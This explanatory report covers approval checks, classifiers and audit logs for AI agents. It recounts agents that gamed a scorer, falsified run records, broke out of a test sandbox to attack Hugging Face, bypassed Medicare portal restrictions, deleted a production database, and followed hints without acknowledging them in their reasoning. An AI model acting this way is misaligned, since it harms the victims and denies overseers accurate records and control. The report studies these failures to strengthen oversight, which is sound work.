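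The volunteers with the plainest prompt refused 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks and the people differed, but the rarity of harmful requests in Anthropic's experiment probably explains part of the gap. People stay alert when they expect half the requests to be harmful, but a programmer who has approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

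Good approval prompts also take time to review. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed approval. Reviewing those at 33 seconds each would take more than six and a half hours.

A limit in code can miss the same problem as a prompt. If the refund agent pays £90 three times on one order, each payment is under the £100 limit, but the total is £270. The harness therefore has to add up the refunds on an order rather than check each one alone. Laws can also leave unclear what should be checked. Huang notes that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify whether people should oversee single operations or their outcome.

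### Two hundred false alarms

If people miss most dangerous commands, a classifier that catches 95% of them will catch more than people do, but its usefulness also depends on how rare those commands are.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It catches 9 or 10 of the harmful actions. It also flags 2% of the other 9,990, which is about 200 false alarms. If $p$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

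$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.045$$

Only about one alarm in 22 is real. A person who must review every alarm may well start dismissing them, as users do with permission prompts.

Anthropic has published error rates for the two-stage classifier in Claude Code. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage reconsiders what the filter flagged. The table applies the published rates to the same 10,000 actions.

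| Check | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms but misses one more action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the action, since a missed deletion of a live database could easily do more harm than 800 interruptions.

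The false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 real tool calls, but the share of harmful actions caught is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which didn't amount to permission to overwrite the project's history.

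False alarms are less disruptive if no person has to deal with them. In Claude Code, a blocked request goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This prevents much of the alarm fatigue, but the reviewer can still miss actions it should block. Trębacz and colleagues, who built a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, don't expect such systems ever to provide "deterministic guarantees".

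### Checks that fail together

A builder might respond by adding a second check. If the first misses 10% of harmful actions and the second also misses 10%, multiplying suggests that only 1% will get past both. In general, however, the chance that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

The last term is the second check's miss rate on the actions that the first missed. It equals 10% only if the two checks fail independently. Suppose instead that 8% of harmful actions are of a kind that neither check can recognise. Each check still misses 10% overall, but about 8% of harmful actions get past both, eight times the 1% predicted by multiplying the two miss rates.

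In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers approved 110 of those. If the two had missed commands independently, about 100 would have got past both. The difference is small because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands anyway, but they caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

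Checks are most likely to fail together when they examine the same evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes "make clean", a standard command for this. What the command deletes depends on a file in the project, so it removes the temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. A check that reads only the command's text cannot distinguish the two cases, and adding more checks of the same kind would not help.

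Wu and colleagues tested five approval systems that decide from text, on 682 tasks. Harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks with these systems and in 19.7% with no approval. The best of the five was Claude Code's auto mode, although Wu and colleagues ran it with other companies' models. A difference in the commands helps explain why its result was modest despite the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, whereas much of the harm in Wu and colleagues' tasks didn't appear in the command's text.

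Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and shows a reviewing model what changed. This reduced harm to 6.7%. The team also built a second set of tasks, with the danger hidden inside a tool. On these, Caper blocked only 1% of harmless commands, while the same reviewer without the report of changes blocked 62%. Better evidence therefore reduced both harm and needless blocking, which making the reviewer stricter can't do. A sealed copy can show which files a command would delete, but the shop can't try out a real payment and then take it back.

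Anthropic gives its checks different inputs to try to keep them from failing together. One scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions. The other receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly. Without the tool results, however, the second check can't be used to determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

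A coded limit can also contain the same error as the model. Suppose the shop's builder, like the model, wrongly assumes that the refund tool works in pence and so writes the £100 limit as 10,000. The model requests 4,000, which is below 10,000, and the customer receives £4,000. The same misunderstanding lets the refund past both the £100 rule in the prompt and the £100 limit in the code.

### Is a missing guardrail a cause?

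When an agent issues a £4,000 refund that a limit would have stopped, an investigator has to decide whether the missing limit caused the loss or only allowed it.

Under the matched-control method, a missing limit can be called a cause if the harm occurs without the limit and disappears when someone adds it. Wang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in their defence tests, and they also list unchecked authority as a root cause.

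But a missing limit doesn't make an agent do anything. Thousands of correct refunds can go out without one, and the bad refund differs from them because it used the wrong unit. The test also counts too many things as causes, since it includes anything that would have prevented the loss. The payment company could have prevented it by querying the refund, and the bank by delaying it, yet hardly anyone would list the bank's failure to delay a payment as a cause.

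The shop's missing limit differs from the bank's missing delay because somebody at the shop or the software company should have supplied the limit. An experiment can show that a guardrail would have worked, but not that anyone had a duty to provide it. Wang and colleagues' definition of unchecked authority includes a standard of this kind, what "a human process would require", and people may disagree about what that is.

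An incident report can avoid most of this dispute by explaining separately why the agent made the request and why nothing stopped it. For the refund, the tool description didn't name the unit, and the payment system had no limit. Correcting the description prevents one mistake, while adding a limit also protects the shop from large errors that nobody has thought of yet. The limit is therefore often the more urgent repair, even if the description better explains why the agent asked for £4,000.

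### The cost of strict limits

A shop could prevent its agent from making mistaken refunds by removing the refund tool, but the agent couldn't issue correct refunds either. Less drastic limits also prevent some legitimate work. With confirmation by a simulated user, GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. Hossain and colleagues tested a gate that blocked anything their monitor judged harmful or couldn't assess. In 240 runs, the gate cut the number of harmful actions carried out by two small models from 110 to 13. In another 240 runs, it cut the number of harmless tasks they completed from 214 to 206. When the monitor received only part of the information it needed, one of the models completed 77% of its harmless tasks.

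Overly strict limits can also make an agent less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits. If an approval prompt leads a quarter of users to turn off all prompts, it may protect them less than a narrower prompt that they would keep on.

These drawbacks are smallest when the limits let ordinary work proceed without review. Of the 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. An automatic reviewer handled the other 720 and refused seven, and only three of those refusals ended with a question to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide advises developers whose agents trigger too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding a specific folder the agent needs. Limits on the refund agent could similarly let it pay small refunds at once, hold larger ones for staff, and cap the total for each order.

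This arrangement is much harder to use for agents whose ordinary work is consequential. Some engineers want agents to respond to failures in live systems at night, before waking anyone. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, points out that such an agent needs permission to change those systems without a person's approval. He expects agents to fix many failures successfully, but worries that an agent will make a complicated one worse before a person gets involved. Isolating the agent would prevent that, but would also stop it from fixing anything. A company that wants the repairs can still rule out particular actions, such as deleting backups, but it has to accept some risk from the actions it allows.

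## Logs that allow an agent's actions to be reconstructed

Guardrails don't remove all risk, so a company also needs to be able to find out afterwards what its agent did. Investigators can use only the fields that the builder chose to log, usually long before anyone knew which questions would matter.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a system auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what happened, whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

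### Five refund logs, each with one field missing

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer £140 after a staff member approves the request. A month later, the shop's accountant questions the payment. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, and a gap in any of them can stop the accountant from working out what happened.

| Dimension | Missing field | What the accountant can't establish |
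|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | The amount | How much the agent asked the payment company to pay |
| Lifecycle coverage | The status of each attempt | Whether the agent had already tried and been refused |
| Policy checkability | The approval | Whether the payment complied with the £100 rule |
| Responsibility attribution | Who started the request | Whether it came from the customer, an employee or another agent |
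| Evidence integrity | The code that ties each entry to the one before | Whether somebody changed the entry later |

**Action recoverability** has two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that survive for each logged action:

$$RF = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{fields recovered for action } i}{\text{fields needed for action } i}$$

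If the lookup, the refund and the email each need four fields, and only the refund amount is missing, coverage is 100% and fidelity is $(1 + 0.75 + 1)/3$, or about 92%. Both scores look good, but the accountant doesn't know how much was refunded. A shop would do better to specify which fields are essential than to set a target for average fidelity.

**Lifecycle coverage** refers to which phases of a run the log records, including retries, refusals and approvals. Suppose the member of staff had rejected the £140 refund, and the agent had then paid £70 twice, each time under the limit. If the log listed only completed payments, the accountant would see two ordinary refunds. She needs the rejection in the log to see that the agent got round it.

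Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases that the log covers and how much activity falls in the gaps, because a log that covers 90% of phases may be missing one step or a thousand. They also point out that the absence of a retry from the log could mean either that no retry took place or that nobody logged it. Entries that mark the start and end of each phase would help.

This record should also include compaction and incoming messages. In the OpenClaw inbox incident, it is unclear whether Summer Yue's orders to stop reached the model. A record of the text the model received on each pass would show whether they did.

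**Responsibility attribution** means tracing an action back through everyone and everything that took part in it. If the shop adds a complaints agent that passes requests to the refund agent, a log that names only the refund agent may lead the builder to correct the wrong agent's instructions. Tracing the action identifies who was involved but doesn't establish whether any of them deserves blame.

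**Evidence integrity** has four levels in the scheme. At level 0, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the system only allows new entries at the end. Level 2 adds a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes. Each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = \text{hash}(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

where $r_i$ is the content of entry $i$. If somebody changes £140 to £40, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, however. Level 3 therefore adds digital signatures, which an outsider can check and which nobody can forge without the signing key.

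Signing a log doesn't prove that nobody changed it before it was signed. It also doesn't prove that the entries are correct, since the harness may have recorded the wrong amount in the first place.

### How one omitted field makes a rule undecidable

The shop requires approval before it pays a refund above £100. An investigator who checks the log against this rule can conclude that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log is insufficient to decide. Nian and colleagues write the third verdict as $\bot$ and prove a proposition about when it occurs.

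Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide a rule $\pi$, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose entries could help. For each step $s$, let $\hat F(s)$ be the fields that the log $\mathcal{L}$ preserves. Then

$$\text{if some } f \in F_\pi \text{ is absent from } \hat F(s) \text{ for every } s \in S_\pi, \text{ then } \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

Checking whether an action followed the rule requires every field in $F_\pi$. If one is missing from every relevant entry, combining entries or storing more events of the same kind can't supply it. For example, a shop that logs 10,000 refunds above £100 but no approvals can't show from the log that any of those refunds complied.

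Nian and colleagues concede that this isn't a deep result, and it nearly follows from their definition of a required field. Applying that definition takes some care. A £40 refund complies whether or not anyone approved it, so the amount alone is enough to show compliance. For larger refunds, the approval can be in a separate entry, provided the log links it to the right payment. The log must also store the times of both the approval and the payment, because an approval given an hour after the payment doesn't satisfy the rule.

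Builders can decide what to log by listing, for each rule the agent must follow, the fields that a later check would need. They can then make the harness store those fields. This works only for rules that a computer can test. A computer can't test "Refund goods that arrived damaged" from the log, because the log contains the customer's claim but not the condition of the goods.

### Logging for debugging and for answerability

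Most agent logs exist to help developers fix software. If a shop's refund tool fails, a developer needs the error message, the timing and the values in the request. A customer who asks why she didn't get her money needs to know which rule the shop applied and who can review the decision, and she needs a reference number.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviews 63 public documents about agents. Of these, 46 are research papers, and the rest are mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The review records how clearly each document describes the means of acting, monitoring and correcting.

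| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The gap is large, but it is in what the documents describe, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Many of the papers were also about other topics, so it isn't surprising that they don't mention complaints. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and a single coder classified them.

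The distinction between a trace and accountability evidence is useful whatever the exact counts are. A trace records an event, such as a sent email. Accountability evidence connects that event to the request that authorised it, the policy that allowed it, the people it affected and someone who can put it right. A developer could have a complete log of tool calls in the right order and still not know why the agent was authorised to email that address.

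A customer can't use a log that only engineers can open, so storing everything wouldn't close this gap. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views of the same record, linked by one identifier. The developer would see errors and timings, the accountant would see approvals and credentials, and the customer would see what happened to her refund and how to dispute it. The shared identifier keeps the customer's version tied to the underlying event.

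### Why the agent's own account is no substitute

An agent's own explanation of its actions is not a substitute for a log. When asked to explain the PocketOS deletion, the agent produced "a written confession enumerating the specific safety rules it had violated", according to the founder, Jer Crane, in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds AI agent deletes company database*.

Some of that confession can be checked. According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, Crane wrote that the rules listed in it matched Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. This is evidence that the rules were in the model's context when it wrote the confession, but it doesn't establish that they were there during the deletion or what part they played in it.

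The rules listed in the confession included a ban on destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. But the agent had deleted the database through a request to Railway, which the ban didn't literally cover. This mismatch is a reason for caution, because a model that has just been accused may well list whatever rules seem to fit. The confession may still be correct, but checking it requires a log made at the time of the deletion.

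Reasoning that the model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it can't be a response to a later accusation, but it may still omit what led to the choice. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention hints they had followed, acknowledging some types only 25% of the time.

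The problem isn't confined to those old models. *Lie to Me* (2026) found unfaithful reasoning across several families of models, with large differences between them. Models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. They also mentioned hints more often in their reasoning than in the answer a user would read. This last comparison relied on keyword matching, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size.

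A low rate of acknowledgement makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer's pressure influenced a refund, and that the model would mention real pressure 25% of the time and never mention pressure that had no effect. If the reasoning contains no mention of it, the probability that pressure played a part is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43$$

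The silence lowers the estimate only from 50% to 43%. These experiments used questions with hints, so the rates may differ for agents that call tools. A builder should still store the reasoning where the supplier makes it available, since an explicit plan to evade a rule would be important evidence. Reasoning that contains no such plan is weak evidence that the agent didn't have one.

### Twenty-two failures that nobody noticed

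A good log is of little use if the errors in it never reach anyone who can act on them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents this problem in a personal assistant that runs continuously on one Mac and sends its results over chat apps. The assistant had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 "silent failures", in which something went wrong while every automated indicator showed normal operation. At least 28 times in these incidents, the system contained an error signal that didn't reach a person in usable form. (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the same term for security flaws in agents' work that passes its tests.)

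| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A safety wrapper relied on a command that the Mac didn't have |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An alert arrived without the cause of the failure |
| Chained fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
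| Missed operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days |

An alert that read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" arrived on two consecutive days. The assistant had used up its free quota with a backup model provider, and the provider's response stated this reason. One program wrapped the response in a general error, the next didn't read the details, and a third passed on only the status code and its standard description. Each step was reasonable on its own, but the person who received the alert couldn't tell what to fix.

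Fabrication is harder to notice because the user receives something that looks like normal output. In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail. A logging function wrote the error to the channel that carried data, so the error messages ended up among the day's collected notes. A model assigned to find themes in those notes then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". This was before the real break-in of July 2026. Changing a few characters in the code sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel and kept them out of the notes.

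The checks could fail silently too. For months, 67 of them ran an empty instruction and passed, because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field. Wu found this by deliberately breaking rules to see whether their checks raised an alarm. A shop can test its log similarly by staging a forbidden refund in a test copy and asking a colleague to reconstruct what happened using only the log.

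The backup failure lasted 60 days partly because macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools. They returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded this as "normal/empty". The operating system's log eventually showed that access had been denied. An empty result should therefore be labeled to show whether the tool found nothing or was denied access, so that no one mistakes a failed check for a normal result.

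A person reading the assistant's output discovered roughly 70% of the failures. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but could have given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

The zero partly reflects how Wu selected the failures. Wu counted only those that had got past the automated indicators, which excluded any problem a test caught at once. The more informative finding is that 12 of the 15 involved something no check had been written to cover, so more checks of the existing kinds would probably have missed them too.

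The data come from one system with one unusually attentive operator, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, helped build the system, wrote the incident reports and classified the causes, with no independent annotator. Failures still undetected at the end of the study are also missing, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may have been more than 60 days.

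### What protected logs cost

Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record, adds little delay. Nian and colleagues, some of whom built Aegis, report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, with 99% of calls delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A refund with three tool calls would take about 25 milliseconds longer, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds for each response.

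Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Even this log falls short on one of the five dimensions, because it records the immediate caller but not the whole chain of responsibility. The 8.3 milliseconds exclude the work of deciding what to store and reviewing it later. Nian and colleagues haven't yet run a complete audit on a deployed system, and all their evidence comes from tools they developed.

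Their evidence that current agents lack good records is weaker. A scan of six open-source projects produced 617 security findings, but a security flaw is only an indirect sign of a poor log. Automated scans also raise many false alarms. When they scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the same tool, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

If a log is missing, investigators can sometimes work out part of what happened. One method slightly alters each agent's word choices in a pattern that someone with the key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, this fell to 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Results like these may suggest where to look, but they are far too unreliable to establish which agent did what.

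The builder also has to install the method before the incident. The method identifies who wrote a passage, not what a tool did, so it can't show whether staff approved a refund. For that, the shop would do better to check other parties' records, such as the payment company's list of transactions.

Loss of privacy is a more serious drawback of logging than loss of speed. A full refund log contains customers' messages, addresses and purchases, along with the names of staff and what they approved. Shi and DiFranzo warn that such records can expose private data to people who don't need it and make it easier to monitor workers. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that logging conflicts with data-protection rules that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible, but they don't establish which remedies would leave a log good enough for an audit.

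A hash chain makes deletion awkward, because removing an entry breaks the links after it. The shop could instead store each customer's message separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that deleting the message leaves the chain intact. The hash should include a secret random value, or somebody could identify a short item such as a phone number by trying every possibility. But once the message is deleted, nobody can use it to decide whether the agent misread the customer.

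How long to keep each field therefore depends on the dispute it might settle. The shop could delete full conversations after a few months but keep the order number, amount, approval and time for as long as customers can contest a refund. Shi and DiFranzo suggest preserving selected evidence once a dispute begins. That way the shop holds less data about customers who have no dispute, but it doesn't help a customer who discovers the problem after the shop has deleted the conversation.

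## Responsibility when the record is missing

Suppose a customer of the household-goods shop discovers in June that the refund agent rejected her claim the previous October. The shop has since deleted the conversation, so nobody can tell her whether the agent misread her message, applied the wrong rule or received a bad result from a tool. Nian and colleagues hold that accountability is impossible in such a case, because "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". Their reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

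1. To hold someone accountable for what an agent did, people must establish what happened, whether the rules allowed it and whose decision it was.
2. For an agent's action, they can establish these things only from a record.
3. So without a record, nobody can be accountable for the action.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it depends heavily on what "accountable" means. In the formal version, an auditor must determine compliance and responsibility from the log alone, which makes the conclusion true almost by definition. Under that definition, a court that reached its verdict from emails and witnesses wouldn't count as holding anyone accountable.

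Shi and DiFranzo use an older definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. He calls people or organisations accountable if they have to answer to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose a consequence. The forum could be a court, a parliament or the shop's owner. This definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether the forum needs a log.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for a loss, and blame is a moral judgement that someone acted badly. The shop is liable for a kettle that arrives cracked even if its staff packed it perfectly and nobody deserves blame. An engineer who ignores a warning may deserve blame even if no harm follows. If the agent refunds 40 customers who never asked, the manager has to explain this to the owner, even though the shop owes those customers nothing.

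### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

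The tribunal never learned why the chatbot had made the mistake. Air Canada supplied no information about how the chatbot worked, and argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

A company can therefore be liable even when nobody knows why its system went wrong. But the tribunal knew the three things the accountability argument requires. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, Air Canada had published its policy, and the airline was responsible for its own website. Without the screenshot, the claim would have been much harder to prove.

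Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product whether or not anyone was careless, so the court doesn't have to find out whose decision led to the defect.

Defenders of the argument can reply that compensation without explanation doesn't prevent a repeat. Suppose the refund agent wrongly rejects $n$ claims a month, each worth $L$, and a share $c$ of those customers complain successfully. If the shop considers only its own money, it will pay for a repair costing $k$ a month when

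$$n \times c \times L > k$$

Twenty wrong rejections of £50 each cost customers £1,000 a month. If one in ten customers gets her money back, the shop pays out £100, so it won't pay for a £300 repair. If customers could see what had happened to their claims and half of them got their money back, the shop would pay out £500 and the repair would be worthwhile.

A shop that does want to fix the agent also has to know what caused the failure. If an agent applies a 60-day return period instead of a 30-day one, the policy document may be outdated or missing, or the model may have misread it. Each cause needs a different fix, even though the compensation is the same.

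### Blocking harm or explaining it

Prevention arguably matters more than explanation. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would have saved the PocketOS database whatever the agent's reasons were, while a perfect log would only have described the loss. If a company can't afford both a hard limit and a better log, it should usually buy the limit first.

A company can often have both limits and a protected log, since the log adds only milliseconds to each tool call. It also needs records to find out whether its limits work. If a payment cap has blocked nothing for a year, records can help show whether the agent makes no large mistakes or the payments are bypassing the cap.

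Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers also need stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms before they will adopt those methods. This is the judgement of a large group of experts, not a measured effect, but it is plausible. If it is right, explaining past harm helps lead developers to build limits, which is another reason not to separate the two.

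### Evidence from outside the agent's log

It is safe to assume that people need some record to learn what an agent did, but it doesn't have to be the agent's own log, which Moffatt never had. It can also be a customer's screenshot, a bank statement or the victim's server logs.

Replication with matched controls doesn't need the company's logs, but it may test a different cause from the one behind the real event. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Australian Medicare intrusion, their agents entered a restricted area by using a sign-in saved in the browser. But OpenAI said in its email reporting the real intrusion that its model had needed no private account or password, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The rebuild therefore appears to test a different mechanism, so the Australian government can't use it to work out how the agent got into its portal.

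A forum can also judge the absence of a record. Someone at the shop decided how long to keep conversations, and the owner can ask why the period was so short. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong, since a company can be accountable for running an agent without adequate logs. But without those logs, the company can't give a reliable account of one particular action, so the forum has to judge the organisation as a whole and may never learn whether the builder, the shop or the model's developer made the mistake.

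### What the stored transcripts revealed about Hugging Face

Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show what records can and can't supply. The table compares when people found out.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Main intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June, US time |
| Victim's own discovery | Announced on 16 July | None before OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
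| OpenAI informs the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| OpenAI or the government announces it | 21 July (OpenAI) | 24 September (Australian government) |

AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI had intended to be closed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

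Hugging Face reconstructed a good deal of the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account of about 17,600 actions. The company recovered them from logs on an outside service that the agents had used and compared them with its own platform logs.

OpenAI's transcripts also showed the agents' reasoning. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had created without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that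 about 700 of them joined the attack.

The transcripts also suggested why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly a way to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's server logs could show what the agents did there, but probably not why they did it.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, the agents falsified the record of what actually ran. In their written reasoning, they discussed fooling the scorer, not people. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but they can't rule out that they missed subtler falsification.

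A second record that the agents can't alter is more useful than digital signatures, which wouldn't have solved this problem because the false information entered the record as it was being made. To compare their two sources, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Gaps within the transcripts reduced the activity they could see to a little over 90%.

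Three people couldn't read this much material in six days, so they used about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although that model had also taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and often adopting the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The totals are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of individual agents' conduct.

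### The decisions that people made

The transcripts record the agents' choices, but a forum would also ask about the choices of OpenAI's staff. The main source on those is OpenAI's own technical report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents' activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service for software packages. They took the service offline and fixed the weakness they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

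OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The report explains that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the significance of the message board, but it doesn't establish whether they should have.

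The outside investigators couldn't settle that question. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards and its own investigation worked, and nearly all their data dated from 7 July or later, after the early warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the narrow date range. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

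They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further, calling for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as US transport-accident investigators, and for the law to require this if companies refuse.

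The record was detailed enough to reconstruct what the agents did, but most of what is known about how the people in charge acted comes from the company's own statements. This gap is serious because a forum can question and penalise people and companies but has no comparable way to hold a model to account.

### Twelve weeks before anyone told Medicare

The Medicare intrusion happened first but became public later. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test when it encountered restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It bypassed them and read non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and reports that ministers called the impact relatively minor.

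About twelve weeks passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. For roughly the first eight, OpenAI had the evidence in its files but apparently hadn't noticed it. It found the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack, and it then took about four more weeks to tell the agency. Better monitoring is needed to shorten the first delay, and a duty to report is needed to shorten the second.

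OpenAI attributed the later delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a similar reason to a parliamentary inquiry but admitted the response "was not good enough". Kwon says in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that the company has learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

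His admission exposes a danger in the accountability argument. If a company has to explain a failure first, it has a respectable reason to stay silent while it investigates. Yet a victim can fix the vulnerability and check its own systems without knowing why the agent acted as it did.

OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia first dealt with it nearly 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. The agency therefore added some delay, though much less than OpenAI did.

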